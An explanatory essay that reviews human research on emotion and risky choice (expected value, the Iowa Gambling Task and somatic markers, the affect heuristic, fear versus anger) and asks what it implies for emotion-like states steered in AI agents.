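# Do emotion-like internal states bias or improve the risk decisions of AI agents?

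## What it means for a feeling to help or harm a risky decision

A risky decision is a choice whose outcome the chooser cannot know in advance. An example is choosing between $5 for certain and a ticket with a 10% chance of paying $100 and otherwise nothing. The standard way to compare such options is by expected value, which is the average of an option's possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, write it as EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ, where each v is a possible payoff and each p its probability. The certain option has an expected value of $5, and the ticket has an expected value of 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $0 = $10. Someone who could make this choice a thousand times should take the ticket every time, since they would finish with about $10,000 instead of $5,000, but a single ticket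 will most likely pay nothing.

People rarely make such choices by arithmetic alone. Nervousness draws them towards the $5 and excitement towards the ticket, and psychologists have long disagreed about when to trust these feelings. The question now applies to AI too, because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, have internal patterns that correspond to fear, anger, calm and other emotions. Researchers can change a model's behaviour by changing these patterns. Whether that makes its decisions better or worse depends largely on how we define "risk decision" and "better".

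### Affect-like states in AI agents

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools and lets it act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can perform complex tasks adaptively, use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used more practical criteria to catalogue 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. An agent had to work with some autonomy, break a high-level goal into steps, change things in the world through its tools, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. In practice, it had to make at least three tool calls without help and have write access to a computer. Such a system can place an order or move money before anyone reviews the decision. Staufer and colleagues add that words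 like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computational processes and don't imply consciousness. "Cautious" and "impulsive" should be read the same way when they describe an agent.

An affect-like state is an internal condition of an AI system whose triggers and effects correspond to those of an emotion. For fear, this would be a pattern of activity that appears when the text describes a threat and pushes the model's output towards what a frightened person might write or choose. The term does not imply that the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who reported such patterns in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, use the phrase "functional emotions" with the same reservation. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) quotes them as saying that their results are evidence that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations influence its behaviour. *Functional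 Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that researchers can investigate what an internal state causes despite uncertainty about consciousness. The term also does not imply a lasting temperament, or even that the emotion is the model's own, since the model reuses the same representations for the emotions of users and story characters.

Some psychologists think that even "functional" overstates what these states do. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that an emotion both interprets a situation and reorganises the whole system in response. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for the length of an episode. Goldenberg and Gross accept that language models do some of the interpreting but deny that they do the reorganising, partly because each pass through the network has a fixed computational structure. That structure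 doesn't seem to rule out reorganisation. How much weight a model gives to each part of its input depends on its internal activity, and an agent makes thousands of passes, each of which takes in what the earlier ones wrote. A state could in principle redirect attention over a whole task, but finding out whether it does requires experiments. A weaker effect would still matter for risk decisions if it switched the choice from the ticket to the $5.

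### Integral and incidental affect

Integral affect is feeling caused by the option or outcome being judged. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a person who feels anxious about how a risky choice may turn out and picks a safer, less lucrative option. Incidental affect is feeling carried over from something unrelated to the decision. The paper cites a finding that stock markets across 26 countries did better on sunny days, presumably because sunshine lifted investors' moods and they mistook the mood for optimism about shares. An AI agent could show counterparts of both. A fear-like pattern might appear because a proposed trade could wipe out the account (integral), or because a user wrote about a frightening diagnosis earlier in the session (incidental).

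In people, integral affect can harm a decision and incidental affect can improve one. Lerner and colleagues note that someone with an integral fear of flying may drive instead, although driving the same distance is far more likely to kill them. Pham reports in *Emotion and Rationality*, a review of experiments on people, that mild sadness from an unrelated source tends to make reasoning more careful. Still, an incidental feeling carries no information about the option being considered, so any benefit is a side effect. People also tend to stop treating their mood as information about the option once someone points out where it came from.

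The distinction affects how much the AI experiments can show. In many of them, researchers add an emotion pattern to the model (activation steering) or put an emotional scene in the prompt. The gamble itself doesn't trigger the resulting state, so the state is closest to incidental affect. If a model steered towards fear turns down a good bet, that reveals little about whether its own reaction to a bad bet would have protected it. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Vastfjall, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) notes that research on integral affect and research on incidental affect have seldom been combined, so human studies offer limited guidance on mixtures of the two.

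### Risk attitude, caution and impulsivity

"Taking risks" covers at least three different things, and an emotion could change one of them and leave the others alone.

Risk attitude is how far a decision-maker seeks or avoids uncertain options, given the same beliefs about the odds. Suppose two agents trade for the same client. Each can sell a holding today for $1,000, or wait for a court ruling that will make it worth $2,200 or nothing, with equal odds. Both calculate that waiting is worth $1,100 on average. One sells and the other waits, and neither has made a factual error. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) shows that options with the same expected value can carry very different risks. A coin flip for +10 or −1 and a coin flip for +1,000,010 or −1,000,001 both have an expected value of 4.5. A risk-neutral chooser is indifferent between them,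 but most people are not. In one set of lottery experiments cited in the paper, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the condition.

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people actually value such outcomes. Its value function measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now. The curve flattens in both directions, so the step from $0 to $100 matters more than the step from $1,000 to $1,100. It is also steeper for losses than for gains. This is called loss aversion, and it is usually measured by lambda, the weight on a loss relative to an equal gain. For example, a coin flip that wins $15 or loses $10 has an expected value of 0.5 × $15 − 0.5 × $10 = +$2.50. At a lambda of 2, the loss counts as if it were $20, so the sum becomes 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 20 = −2.5 and the person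 refuses. They would accept only if the prize exceeded $20.

Experimenters estimate lambda by offering people many such flips and finding the point where they are indifferent, as *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness* explains. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955. But loss aversion is only one source of risk aversion. The choice between $5 and the ticket involves no losses, unless the chooser already thinks of the $5 as theirs.

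A decision-maker is more cautious when it needs less evidence of danger before acting on it. An agent that checks photographs of crane welds for cracks must decide how much a mark has to look like a crack before it flags the weld, because some harmless scratches look like cracks and some cracks look like scratches. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgments, separates this threshold from the agent's ability to tell cracks from scratches. If that ability is fixed, as Lynn and colleagues point out, the agent cannot miss fewer cracks without raising more false alarms.

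Impulsivity is committing early, chasing losses or preferring quick rewards when doing so worsens long-run results. For example, an agent might place repeated $10 bets in a game that returns an average of 95 cents on the dollar, then stake $80 after four losses to win the money back. The odds haven't changed, but the expected loss on the next bet has risen from 50 cents to $4. Impulsivity need not involve a liking for risk, since taking $5 today over a guaranteed $10 next month is also impulsive. Pham separates impulsivity from risk-taking, which is useful because emotions can affect them differently. Intense negative emotions fairly reliably weaken self-control, for instance among dieters and people trying to quit smoking, but they can either increase or decrease risk-taking.

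An agent may decline a trade because it dislikes the spread of outcomes, because it read an ambiguous news item as a sign of trouble, or because it wanted the money that was available soonest. From the refusal alone, an experimenter cannot tell which of these an emotion changed.

### Standards for a better decision

A riskier decision can be the better one, though writers on emotion sometimes treat "less risky" and "better" as the same thing. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories*, for example, describes one hypothesis that good moods improve decisions by making them less risky. *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, by Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, reports an experiment in which betting was the better choice on average. In each of 20 rounds, participants could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that left them with either nothing or $2.50, according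 to Discover's *Do Emotions Cloud Common Sense?* Betting every time yields $25 on average, and never betting yields $20. Patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion bet in 84% of rounds and earned $25.70, while participants without brain damage bet in 58% and earned $22.80, according to *Baba Shiv*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business article about the study's lead author.

By the standard of expected payoff, feeling therefore made decisions worse, but not by much. Expected earnings at those betting rates are $24.20 and $22.90, so the difference in policy was worth about $1.30, and the rest of the gap looks like luck with the coin. The result also doesn't carry over to every gamble. Lerner and colleagues report that patients with damage to one such region keep choosing a riskier option over a safer one, even to the point of bankruptcy. They attribute this to missing somatic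 markers, which are bodily warning signals learned from past outcomes.

Two further standards apply to judgments about danger: how well the decision-maker separates dangerous cases from safe ones, and how much its errors cost. In an invented example that shows how they differ, an agent inspects 1,000 welds, 10 of which have cracks. Each needless re-inspection costs $500. The agent can work at either of two settings.

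| Setting | Cracks found | False alarms | Cost of errors if a missed crack costs $100,000 | Cost of errors if a missed crack costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less cautious | 6 of 10 | 20 | $410,000 | $30,000 |
| More cautious | 9 of 10 | 150 | $175,000 | $80,000 |

The more cautious setting is much better on a crane that carries heavy loads and much worse where a crack does little damage. It lowers the agent's threshold for flagging a weld but doesn't make the agent better at detecting cracks. The usual measure of that ability is d′, the distance between typical dangerous and typical safe signals in units of the noise, and it is about 2.3 in both settings. Expected cost is lowest when the agent flags a weld if the probability of a crack exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed crack. That threshold is about 0.5% for the dangerous crane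 and 9% where a crack does little damage.

In people, emotion can affect either separation (d′) or the placement of the line. In the experiment behind *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, the threat of an electric shock raised d′ slightly, from 1.55 to 1.66, with no evidence that the line moved. Locke and Robinson (2021) describe the opposite pattern in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, which re-analyses a task where participants told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for recognising the high tone. People with anxiety or low mood heard the difference about as well as the comparison group (d′ of 3.5 against 3.6). The line that earns the most lay at −0.4, but the comparison group set theirs at −0.13 on average and the group with anxiety or low mood at 0.05, so both groups gave up money and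 the group with anxiety or low mood gave up more.

Another standard is consistency. A person who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and should not pay more for a part than for the whole. Strong feelings can make people inconsistent. Pham cites a study in which people offered more for flight insurance against death by terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause. Consistency alone is a weak test, because an agent that always takes the surest option is perfectly consistent but gives up half of the expected payoff in the choice between $5 and the ticket.

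The last standard is whether the decision fits what the user wants, and it can reverse the verdict on the coin experiment. Someone who bets in all 20 rounds has about a 13% chance of finishing with less than the $20 they could have kept. A user who needs that $20 for rent may reasonably want an agent that declines, even though declining lowers the expected payoff. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a proxy agent, which stands in for its user and should copy the user's risk attitude, from an off-the-shelf tool, which exists to produce good outcomes, so its developers may set the attitude themselves. Even a proxy's user can have conflicting wishes. In their retirement example, a saver who dislikes risk picks the safe investment every time and very probably ends up with far less than a mixed portfolio would have paid. If she also wants to avoid being poor in old age, an agent that shares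 her nervousness about each investment will serve one of her preferences at the expense of the other.

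## Somatic markers and the Iowa Gambling Task

The best-known case that emotion helps people make risky decisions comes from patients whose emotions were dulled by brain damage. Antonio Damasio, a neurologist then at the University of Iowa, studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes patients who had been successful before the damage but afterwards struggled to plan a working day, chose unsuitable friends and partners, and lost money. Their IQ, memory, language and logic remained normal, but they showed little feeling in situations that would once have upset or pleased them. Damasio found no other deficit that could explain the bad decisions, so he proposed that the loss of emotion was causing them.

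### How a marker forms and acts

Suppose a woman puts her savings into a friend's restaurant, the restaurant fails, and the loss makes her feel sick. On Damasio's account, her brain stores a link between this kind of situation and that bodily state. The brain doesn't need to store the state itself, since the body can produce it again. Damasio places the link in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the facts about the restaurant elsewhere, so a patient could lose one and keep the other.

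A year later another friend asks her to invest in a bar. She remembers the restaurant, and the stored link brings back the sick feeling in one of two ways. In the "body loop", her stomach tightens and her brain registers the change. In the "as if body loop", the brain regions that normally register such changes take on the same pattern without any change in her body. Damasio suspects that people use the "as if" loop more often.

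The re-activated state then marks the option as good or bad. If she notices the feeling, it works as an alarm. If she doesn't, it can still bias her against the bar, for instance through chemical messengers such as dopamine that change how she reasons about the choice. Either way, it acts before she has finished deliberating, so she can drop the bar at once and focus on the remaining options. Damasio claims only that markers reduce the number of options and outcomes that reasoning has to cover, not that they replace reasoning. Without markers, every option looks about equally good, and the person has to work through them all, slowly and often badly.

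One early test measured skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes people sweat. Damasio's team showed people neutral pictures, such as landscapes, and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies. Healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes reacted to the disturbing pictures, but patients with ventromedial damage did not. The ventromedial patients still responded normally to a loud noise or a deep breath, so their bodies could react, but not to the meaning of a picture.

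### Four decks of cards

The patients' trouble was obvious in daily life, but standard laboratory tests didn't detect it. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game to reveal it, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. A player receives $2,000 in play money and takes cards one at a time from four decks, trying to make as much profit as possible. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know the payoffs, or that the game stops after 100 cards.

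Each card from deck A or B pays $100, and each card from deck C or D pays $50. Over ten cards, however, A and B pay $1,000 and take back $1,250, a loss of $250. C and D pay $500 and take back $250, a gain of $250. So a card from A or B costs the player $25 on average, and a card from C or D earns $25. The penalties come at fixed places in each deck, and their order turned out to matter. The totals below follow from the card-by-card schedule in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*

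| Deck | Pays per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Total after eight cards | Total after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | +$150 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | +$800 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$400 | +$250 |

Bechara and colleagues tested 44 healthy people, seven patients with ventromedial damage, and nine with damage elsewhere in the brain. Healthy players tried all the decks, leaned towards A and B early on, and then moved to C and D. Patients with damage elsewhere did equally well, but those with ventromedial damage kept going back to A and B. One of them, a typical case called E.V.R., played three more times over the following months without improving, while healthy players who repeated the game got better at it.

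After a big penalty, the patients left the deck, as healthy players did, but they came back to it sooner. In a version of the game that put the penalties first and the rewards later, immediate penalties influenced them more than delayed rewards. Bechara and colleagues concluded that immediate prospects guided the patients in both games, and that they were neither unusually greedy for rewards nor indifferent to punishment.

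A follow-up experiment also measured skin conductance. Damasio reports that healthy players began to show a strong skin response in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and that this response grew as the game went on. They showed no comparable response before taking a card from a good deck. The patients responded normally when they lost money but showed no response before taking a card. If the response is a marker, losses still aroused a bodily state in the patients, but that state did not return when they reached for the same deck again.

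In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Damasio's group made the bolder claim that unconscious biases guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without them. They stopped the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask players what they knew about it. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by around card 50 and could explain the game by around card 80. The group reported that these players were choosing well, and showing the skin response, before they knew which decks were risky. Some patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them.

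### What the players knew

Tiago Maia and James McClelland doubted that the players had known so little. A request such as "Tell me all you know" can miss knowledge that a player considers too tentative to mention. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, put the original questions to 20 students and a detailed questionnaire to another 20. The questionnaire asked players to rate each deck and to name the one they would pick if they had to stick with it. It also asked what each deck paid, how many cards in ten carried a penalty, and how large the average penalty was. From these answers Maia and McClelland calculated what a player should expect to earn per card:

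expected result = payment − (penalties per ten cards ÷ 10) × average penalty

For a player with accurate estimates of deck A, this gives $100 − 0.5 × $250 = −$25.

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. Deck B is far ahead after eight cards, so a player who favours it early is following the evidence. They therefore counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks with the best average results for that player so far.

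By this standard, most players could identify a good deck when first asked, after 20 cards. Throughout the game they tended to identify good decks more reliably than they chose them. Nearly everyone who chose well could give estimates that justified the choice. The students who answered the original questions reproduced the main 1997 results, so the new finding probably came from better questions rather than better-informed players. The long questionnaire doesn't seem to have taught people the game, since the two groups chose about equally well.

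Maia and McClelland acknowledge that this does not prove conscious knowledge drove the choices, because players may have worked out their answers only when asked. They claim that an unconscious marker is not needed to explain why healthy players do well. They also point out that the 1997 evidence that players chose well before having any hunch was not statistically significant.

The skin responses are also ambiguous. The bad decks have larger swings as well as worse averages, so a response to high stakes would look the same as a warning. When another team rebuilt the game so that the good decks had the larger swings, players showed stronger skin responses before the good decks but still picked them. Damasio's group suggested that these responses might have reflected a positive marker. That is possible, but it means that skin conductance alone cannot show whether a marker is positive or negative.

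Maia and McClelland also offered a different explanation of the patients' behaviour, that they struggle to abandon a preference once they have learned it. Each penalty arrives with the card that causes it, so even a player who cares only about immediate results could learn to avoid the bad decks. But Deck B gives at least eight wins in a row before its $1,250 penalty, and a player who has learned to like it must then unlearn this. Patients with ventromedial damage find such reversals hard even in simple tasks, such as learning which of two patterns to touch for points. When Fellows and Farah shuffled the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, the patients did about as well as healthy players. If the patients had lacked a general warning signal for bad decks, they should have struggled with the shuffled game too.

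### The reply from Damasio's group

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, answered that their hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal is present, and had never depended on players being ignorant. Because some patients knew which decks were bad but chose them anyway and showed no skin response, they argued that knowledge alone produces neither good play nor the skin response. They also argued that giving up a deck that used to pay requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker.

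The patients who knew better but still chose badly are the group's best evidence, but their behavior has other possible explanations. The damage might cut both the route from knowledge to action and the route from knowledge to the sweat glands. The missing skin response would then be a second symptom, not the cause of the bad choices. Maia and McClelland (2005) added that the ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper brain region, and that damage to the connected parts of the striatum also disrupts reversal learning. A signal could take that route without involving the body. They also found that by card 50, roughly where the 1997 experiment placed the first hunches, at least 80% of their players already knew that the $50 decks were better. Some of the healthy players who knew more than they acted on were probably still sampling the other decks to learn about them, which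 is sensible when the payoffs are uncertain.

Later experiments have given the hypothesis little support. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, recorded skin conductance and questioned players every ten cards. The players did well, and most showed partial knowledge, typically from about card 20. Their skin responses before a choice did not differ between good and bad decks at any stage. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports several more failures to confirm the hypothesis, in a task whose payoffs changed over time. A defender could reply that the signal ran through the "as if" loop and never reached the skin, but if so, the hypothesis is very hard to test by measuring skin conductance. The patients' bad choices are much better established than the claim that a missing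 bodily signal causes them.

### When losing the signal helps

In the coin experiment by Shiv and colleagues, staking a dollar was the better choice on average in every round. Fifteen patients with damage to brain areas that help to process emotion (the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex, or the insular or somatosensory cortex) did better than healthy participants and patients with damage in areas unrelated to emotion. This reversed the usual result, and all 15 had done badly on the card task.

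| Group | Rounds bet | Bet after a loss | Bet after a win | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 patients with damage to emotion-related areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 |
| 19 healthy participants | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 |
| 7 patients with damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 |

The betting rates are better evidence than the earnings, because patients with brain damage outside emotion-related areas bet slightly more often than healthy participants and still earned less. All three groups began by betting in most rounds. The healthy participants and the patients with damage elsewhere then grew warier, and after a loss they bet less than half the time. The patients with damage to emotion-related areas bet about as often after a loss as after a win.

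Healthy participants' reaction to losing a dollar on a fair coin toss pushed them away from the option with the higher expected value, even though the loss was no evidence about the next toss. In the card game, losing $1,250 on deck B is evidence about that deck, and a lasting dislike of it moves a player towards the profitable decks. The same reaction therefore helps when the payoffs are unknown and outcomes reveal them, and hurts when the odds are already known and favourable. Shiv and colleagues make a similar distinction between ambiguity and known risk, though they leave open whether the brain handles the two differently. They also retell Damasio's story of a patient with ventromedial damage who drove calmly over an icy patch where other drivers had panicked, braked and skidded. He remembered not to brake, and fear did not interfere.

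A simpler explanation for both results may be that the patients mind losses less and so accept more gambles of every kind. That would lose them money on decks A and B and earn them money on the coin, with no learned marker involved. The coin experiment can't rule this out because it offers only one gamble. Fellows and Farah's shuffled card game counts against it, because shuffling left the penalties as large as before, so an appetite for risk should have hurt the patients there too. But their patients had frontal damage, whereas nearly half of those in the coin experiment had damage to the amygdala or to areas that register bodily states, so each explanation may be right about some patients.

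### What a machine would need

A language model has no body, but on Damasio's account of the "as if" loop, an internal pattern that stands in for the bodily reaction can be enough. Researchers have begun to look for counterparts in models. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the card task. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) fed stored emotion vectors back into a model during recall. The human theory and the disputes about it suggest four conditions that a machine version of a somatic marker would have to meet.

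An AI agent's equivalent of a somatic marker would have to be learned from outcomes. A loss on deck B should leave a trace that brings back the emotion-like state the next time deck B is on offer. That trace might be stored in the model's weights, in the record of earlier rounds in its prompt, or in a separate memory. A fear pattern that an experimenter adds by hand does not qualify, however strongly it affects the choice, because the agent did not learn it from outcomes.

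The state must also be specific to the option. A model that became more fearful about everything after a loss would avoid decks C and D along with A and B, and would be no better at telling the good decks from the bad ones. The state should also reflect more than the size of the stakes, so it should differ between an option that is bad on average and one that is good on average but has equally large swings. Skin conductance did not differ between the two.

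The state also has to be re-activated at the moment of choice, before the outcome is known. The patients' skin reacted normally when they lost money but not when they were about to risk it. A model would resemble those patients if its fear-like pattern rose when it read about a $1,250 penalty but not when it next considered deck B.

Finally, the state has to affect the model's choices. This has been hard to test in people, because researchers can't switch off a player's bodily signal and leave everything the player knows in place. They can come closer with a model by giving it the full record of wins and losses, suppressing the fear-like pattern while it considers deck B, and seeing whether it goes back to the deck. Suppressing a random pattern of the same size would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. If suppressing the fear-like pattern doesn't change the model's choices,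 the pattern was probably a by-product of what the model had already worked out, which is how Maia and McClelland suggest the human skin response may arise.

A running average of each deck's payoffs could meet all four conditions, but few people would call it an emotion. To count as a somatic marker, the state would also have to be affect-like. One sign of this would be the same pattern appearing when the model reads about threats unrelated to money. Even a working somatic marker could make decisions worse. For example, if it led an agent to avoid the coin toss after two unlucky rounds, the agent would earn less on average.

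## The affect heuristic and the different effects of fear and anger

A somatic marker is learned from an option's past results, but people also have strong feelings about hazards that have never hurt them, such as nuclear power or food additives. These feelings seem to affect how dangerous they think those hazards are. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues use the term "affect heuristic" for judging how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines affect as a quality of "goodness" or "badness" that someone can experience consciously or unconsciously. Relying on one overall impression is easier than weighing every advantage and drawback.

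### One feeling behind two judgments

An activity can be both risky and beneficial. Roller blading, for example, is fun but can lead to collisions with cars. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) argues that risk and benefit should tend to rise together in the real world, because societies usually ban things that are both dangerous and useless. Yet in surveys, the more beneficial people think a hazard is, the less risky they think it is. They tend to see smoking and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines and X-rays as the reverse.

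The affect heuristic would explain this, since both ratings would come from the same feeling. But when asked about risk, people might instead subtract the benefits and report what is left. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to find out which was happening.

In the first study, 54 psychology students in Australia rated 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and solar power, for risk and separately for benefit. About half could take as long as they liked. The others had 5.2 seconds per item, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The inverse relation between risk and benefit ratings was stronger under time pressure. If it came from calculation, it should have been weaker, because hurried students had less time to calculate. For each item, Finucane and colleagues correlated the risk and benefit ratings across students. The average correlation was −0.37 with time pressure and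 −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with time pressure and 0.07 without. When they correlated each student's own ratings across items, the difference was smaller (−0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without) and only borderline significant. The time pressure was also mild, since the hurried students spent about 4.4 seconds on each item and the others about 5.5.

In the second experiment, 219 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a paragraph about each, and rated them again. Each student read about either high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. One paragraph described the safety record and regulation of nuclear power but not its benefits. Students who read it lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. Paragraphs about high benefits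 lowered the average risk rating for all three technologies, but paragraphs about low benefits raised it only for natural gas.

Individual cases varied a lot around these averages. The paragraph changed the rating it was meant to change in only half of the 657 cases. Within that half, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. Still, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two well-powered replications that also found a strong negative relation, so the pattern looks reliable. The role of feeling is less certain, because neither original experiment measured feelings. An overall opinion that involves no emotion might also produce the pattern. Finucane and colleagues note its similarity to the halo effect, in which a good overall opinion of something improves judgments of its particular qualities.

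Whatever its cause, the inverse relation between perceived benefit and perceived risk does the most harm when an option is both attractive and dangerous. A purchasing manager who likes a supplier's low prices might judge the supplier less likely to go bankrupt, even though prices below cost are a warning sign. An AI agent that made the same mistake would calculate expected values from the wrong probabilities, and correct arithmetic would not fix the error.

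### When feelings and beliefs disagree

The affect heuristic describes how feelings shape beliefs. The risk-as-feelings hypothesis, which dates from 2001, holds that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered assessment of it, and that the emotion often determines what they do when this happens. For example, a visitor to a tower with a glass floor may be sure that the glass will hold and still be unable to step onto it. The hypothesis concerns emotions felt while deciding, such as fear or dread, rather than regret that people expect to feel later, which they can weigh like any other consequence.

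Suppose an agent becomes more fearful and then turns down a trade. If its fear works like the affect heuristic, the agent should also estimate a higher chance of loss. If its fear works as the risk-as-feelings hypothesis describes, the estimate could stay the same. The two cases need different remedies, because better information about the odds might correct a wrong estimate but would not help an agent whose estimate was already right.

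### Why fear and anger differ

Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fear and anger have opposite effects on how people judge and take risks, although both are unpleasant. Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safer options, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and preferred riskier ones. The angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people, so how good or bad people felt did not alone explain their estimates.

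Lerner and Keltner explain this by appraisals, the interpretations of a situation that go with an emotion. Fear goes with a sense that the situation is uncertain and out of one's control, while anger goes with a sense of knowing what happened and being able to do something about it. In their account, these appraisals carry over to later, unrelated judgments. Suppose two tenants receive the same eviction notice. One is furious with the landlord and plans to fight, and the other lies awake wondering where she will live. If both then estimate their chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, the angry tenant should give the lower number, because her anger inclines her to see events as predictable and controllable.

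Their first study gave 75 students a standard problem about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so the choice shows how students feel about risk. Students who scored high on fear tended to avoid the gamble, and those who scored high on anger were more willing to take it, whether the question described lives saved or lives lost. In a second study, 601 students estimated their own chances of various good and bad events. Angrier students were more optimistic, while more fearful students were more pessimistic. A third study found that fearful and angry people differed much less in how they judged events that were clearly controllable or clearly not. That fits the appraisal account, since emotions can affect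 people's judgement of an event more when its controllability is unclear. A fourth study induced fear and anger and found the same contrast between them.

*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports a similar result from 973 Americans after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Fear made them estimate higher risks and plan more precautions, and anger had the opposite effects.

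Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, replicated the first three studies with 780 American adults and found less clear-cut results. The table shows how much each outcome changed with each extra point on an emotion questionnaire, holding the other two emotions constant. The questionnaires use different scales, so the signs matter more than the sizes.

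| Outcome | Anger | Fear | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism about all events | +0.22 | −0.21 | +0.34 |
| Optimism about good events | +0.68 | −0.19 | +0.41 |
| Optimism about bad events | −0.20 | −0.22 | +0.28 |
| Preference for the risky disease programme | +0.42 | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.14 |

The results for overall optimism matched what Lerner and Keltner would predict, but angrier people were optimistic only about good events, such as their income doubling. Like fearful people, they were pessimistic about bad events, such as developing cancer or being sued. Fear also did not predict choices in the disease problem.

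The result for anger also depends on the statistical adjustment. Without it, more anger went with slightly less overall optimism (a correlation of −0.15), because angry people in this sample tended to be fearful and unhappy as well. The adjusted figure of +0.22 therefore applies to someone who is angrier than average but no more fearful or unhappy. Such people may be uncommon, but an experimenter who adds only an anger pattern to a model is aiming for roughly this condition.

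Lu and colleagues also measured hope, which is pleasant but, like fear, goes with uncertainty and little control. If these appraisals mattered more than pleasantness, hopeful people should have been pessimistic about ambiguous events, but they were optimistic. The appraisal account explains why anger and fear can differ, but it does not seem to extend to every emotion.

### How large the effects are

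*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) pooled 136 results from 9,544 people. More fear went with less risk-taking or higher estimates of risk. The average correlation was 0.22, so fear accounted for about 5% of the variation. In experiments that induced fear, the average correlation was about 0.15, which means a typical frightened participant would be more risk-averse than about 62% of calm ones.

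Individual results ranged from −0.52 to 0.84, and in a few studies fear was associated with significantly more risk-taking. Among studies of choices, the effect was about twice as large when participants could win real rewards. Studies that produced more intense fear did not find larger effects, which counts against the simple idea that more fear means more caution.

*Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023) pooled another 114 effect sizes from 26 articles on happiness, sadness, fear and anger. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered models towards fear and anger. They summarise these two meta-analyses, and a 2022 one by Bartholomeyczik and colleagues, as showing that in people fear tends to reduce risk-taking, anger tends to increase it, and happiness increases it less than anger does, though results vary between tasks.

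The largest single experiment, reported in *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (Dong, Dreber and colleagues, 2026), found that watching emotional film clips had no detectable effect on risk-taking. It recruited 7,000 people online. Some watched clips meant to produce calm, happiness, fear and anxiety, sadness, or a mixture of sadness, anger and disgust, and then did a risk task with real incentives. Others did the task without a clip. Another group only rated the clips, and their ratings confirmed that the clips produced the intended emotions. An effect as large as the 0.15 average for induced fear would have been hard to miss in a sample this large.

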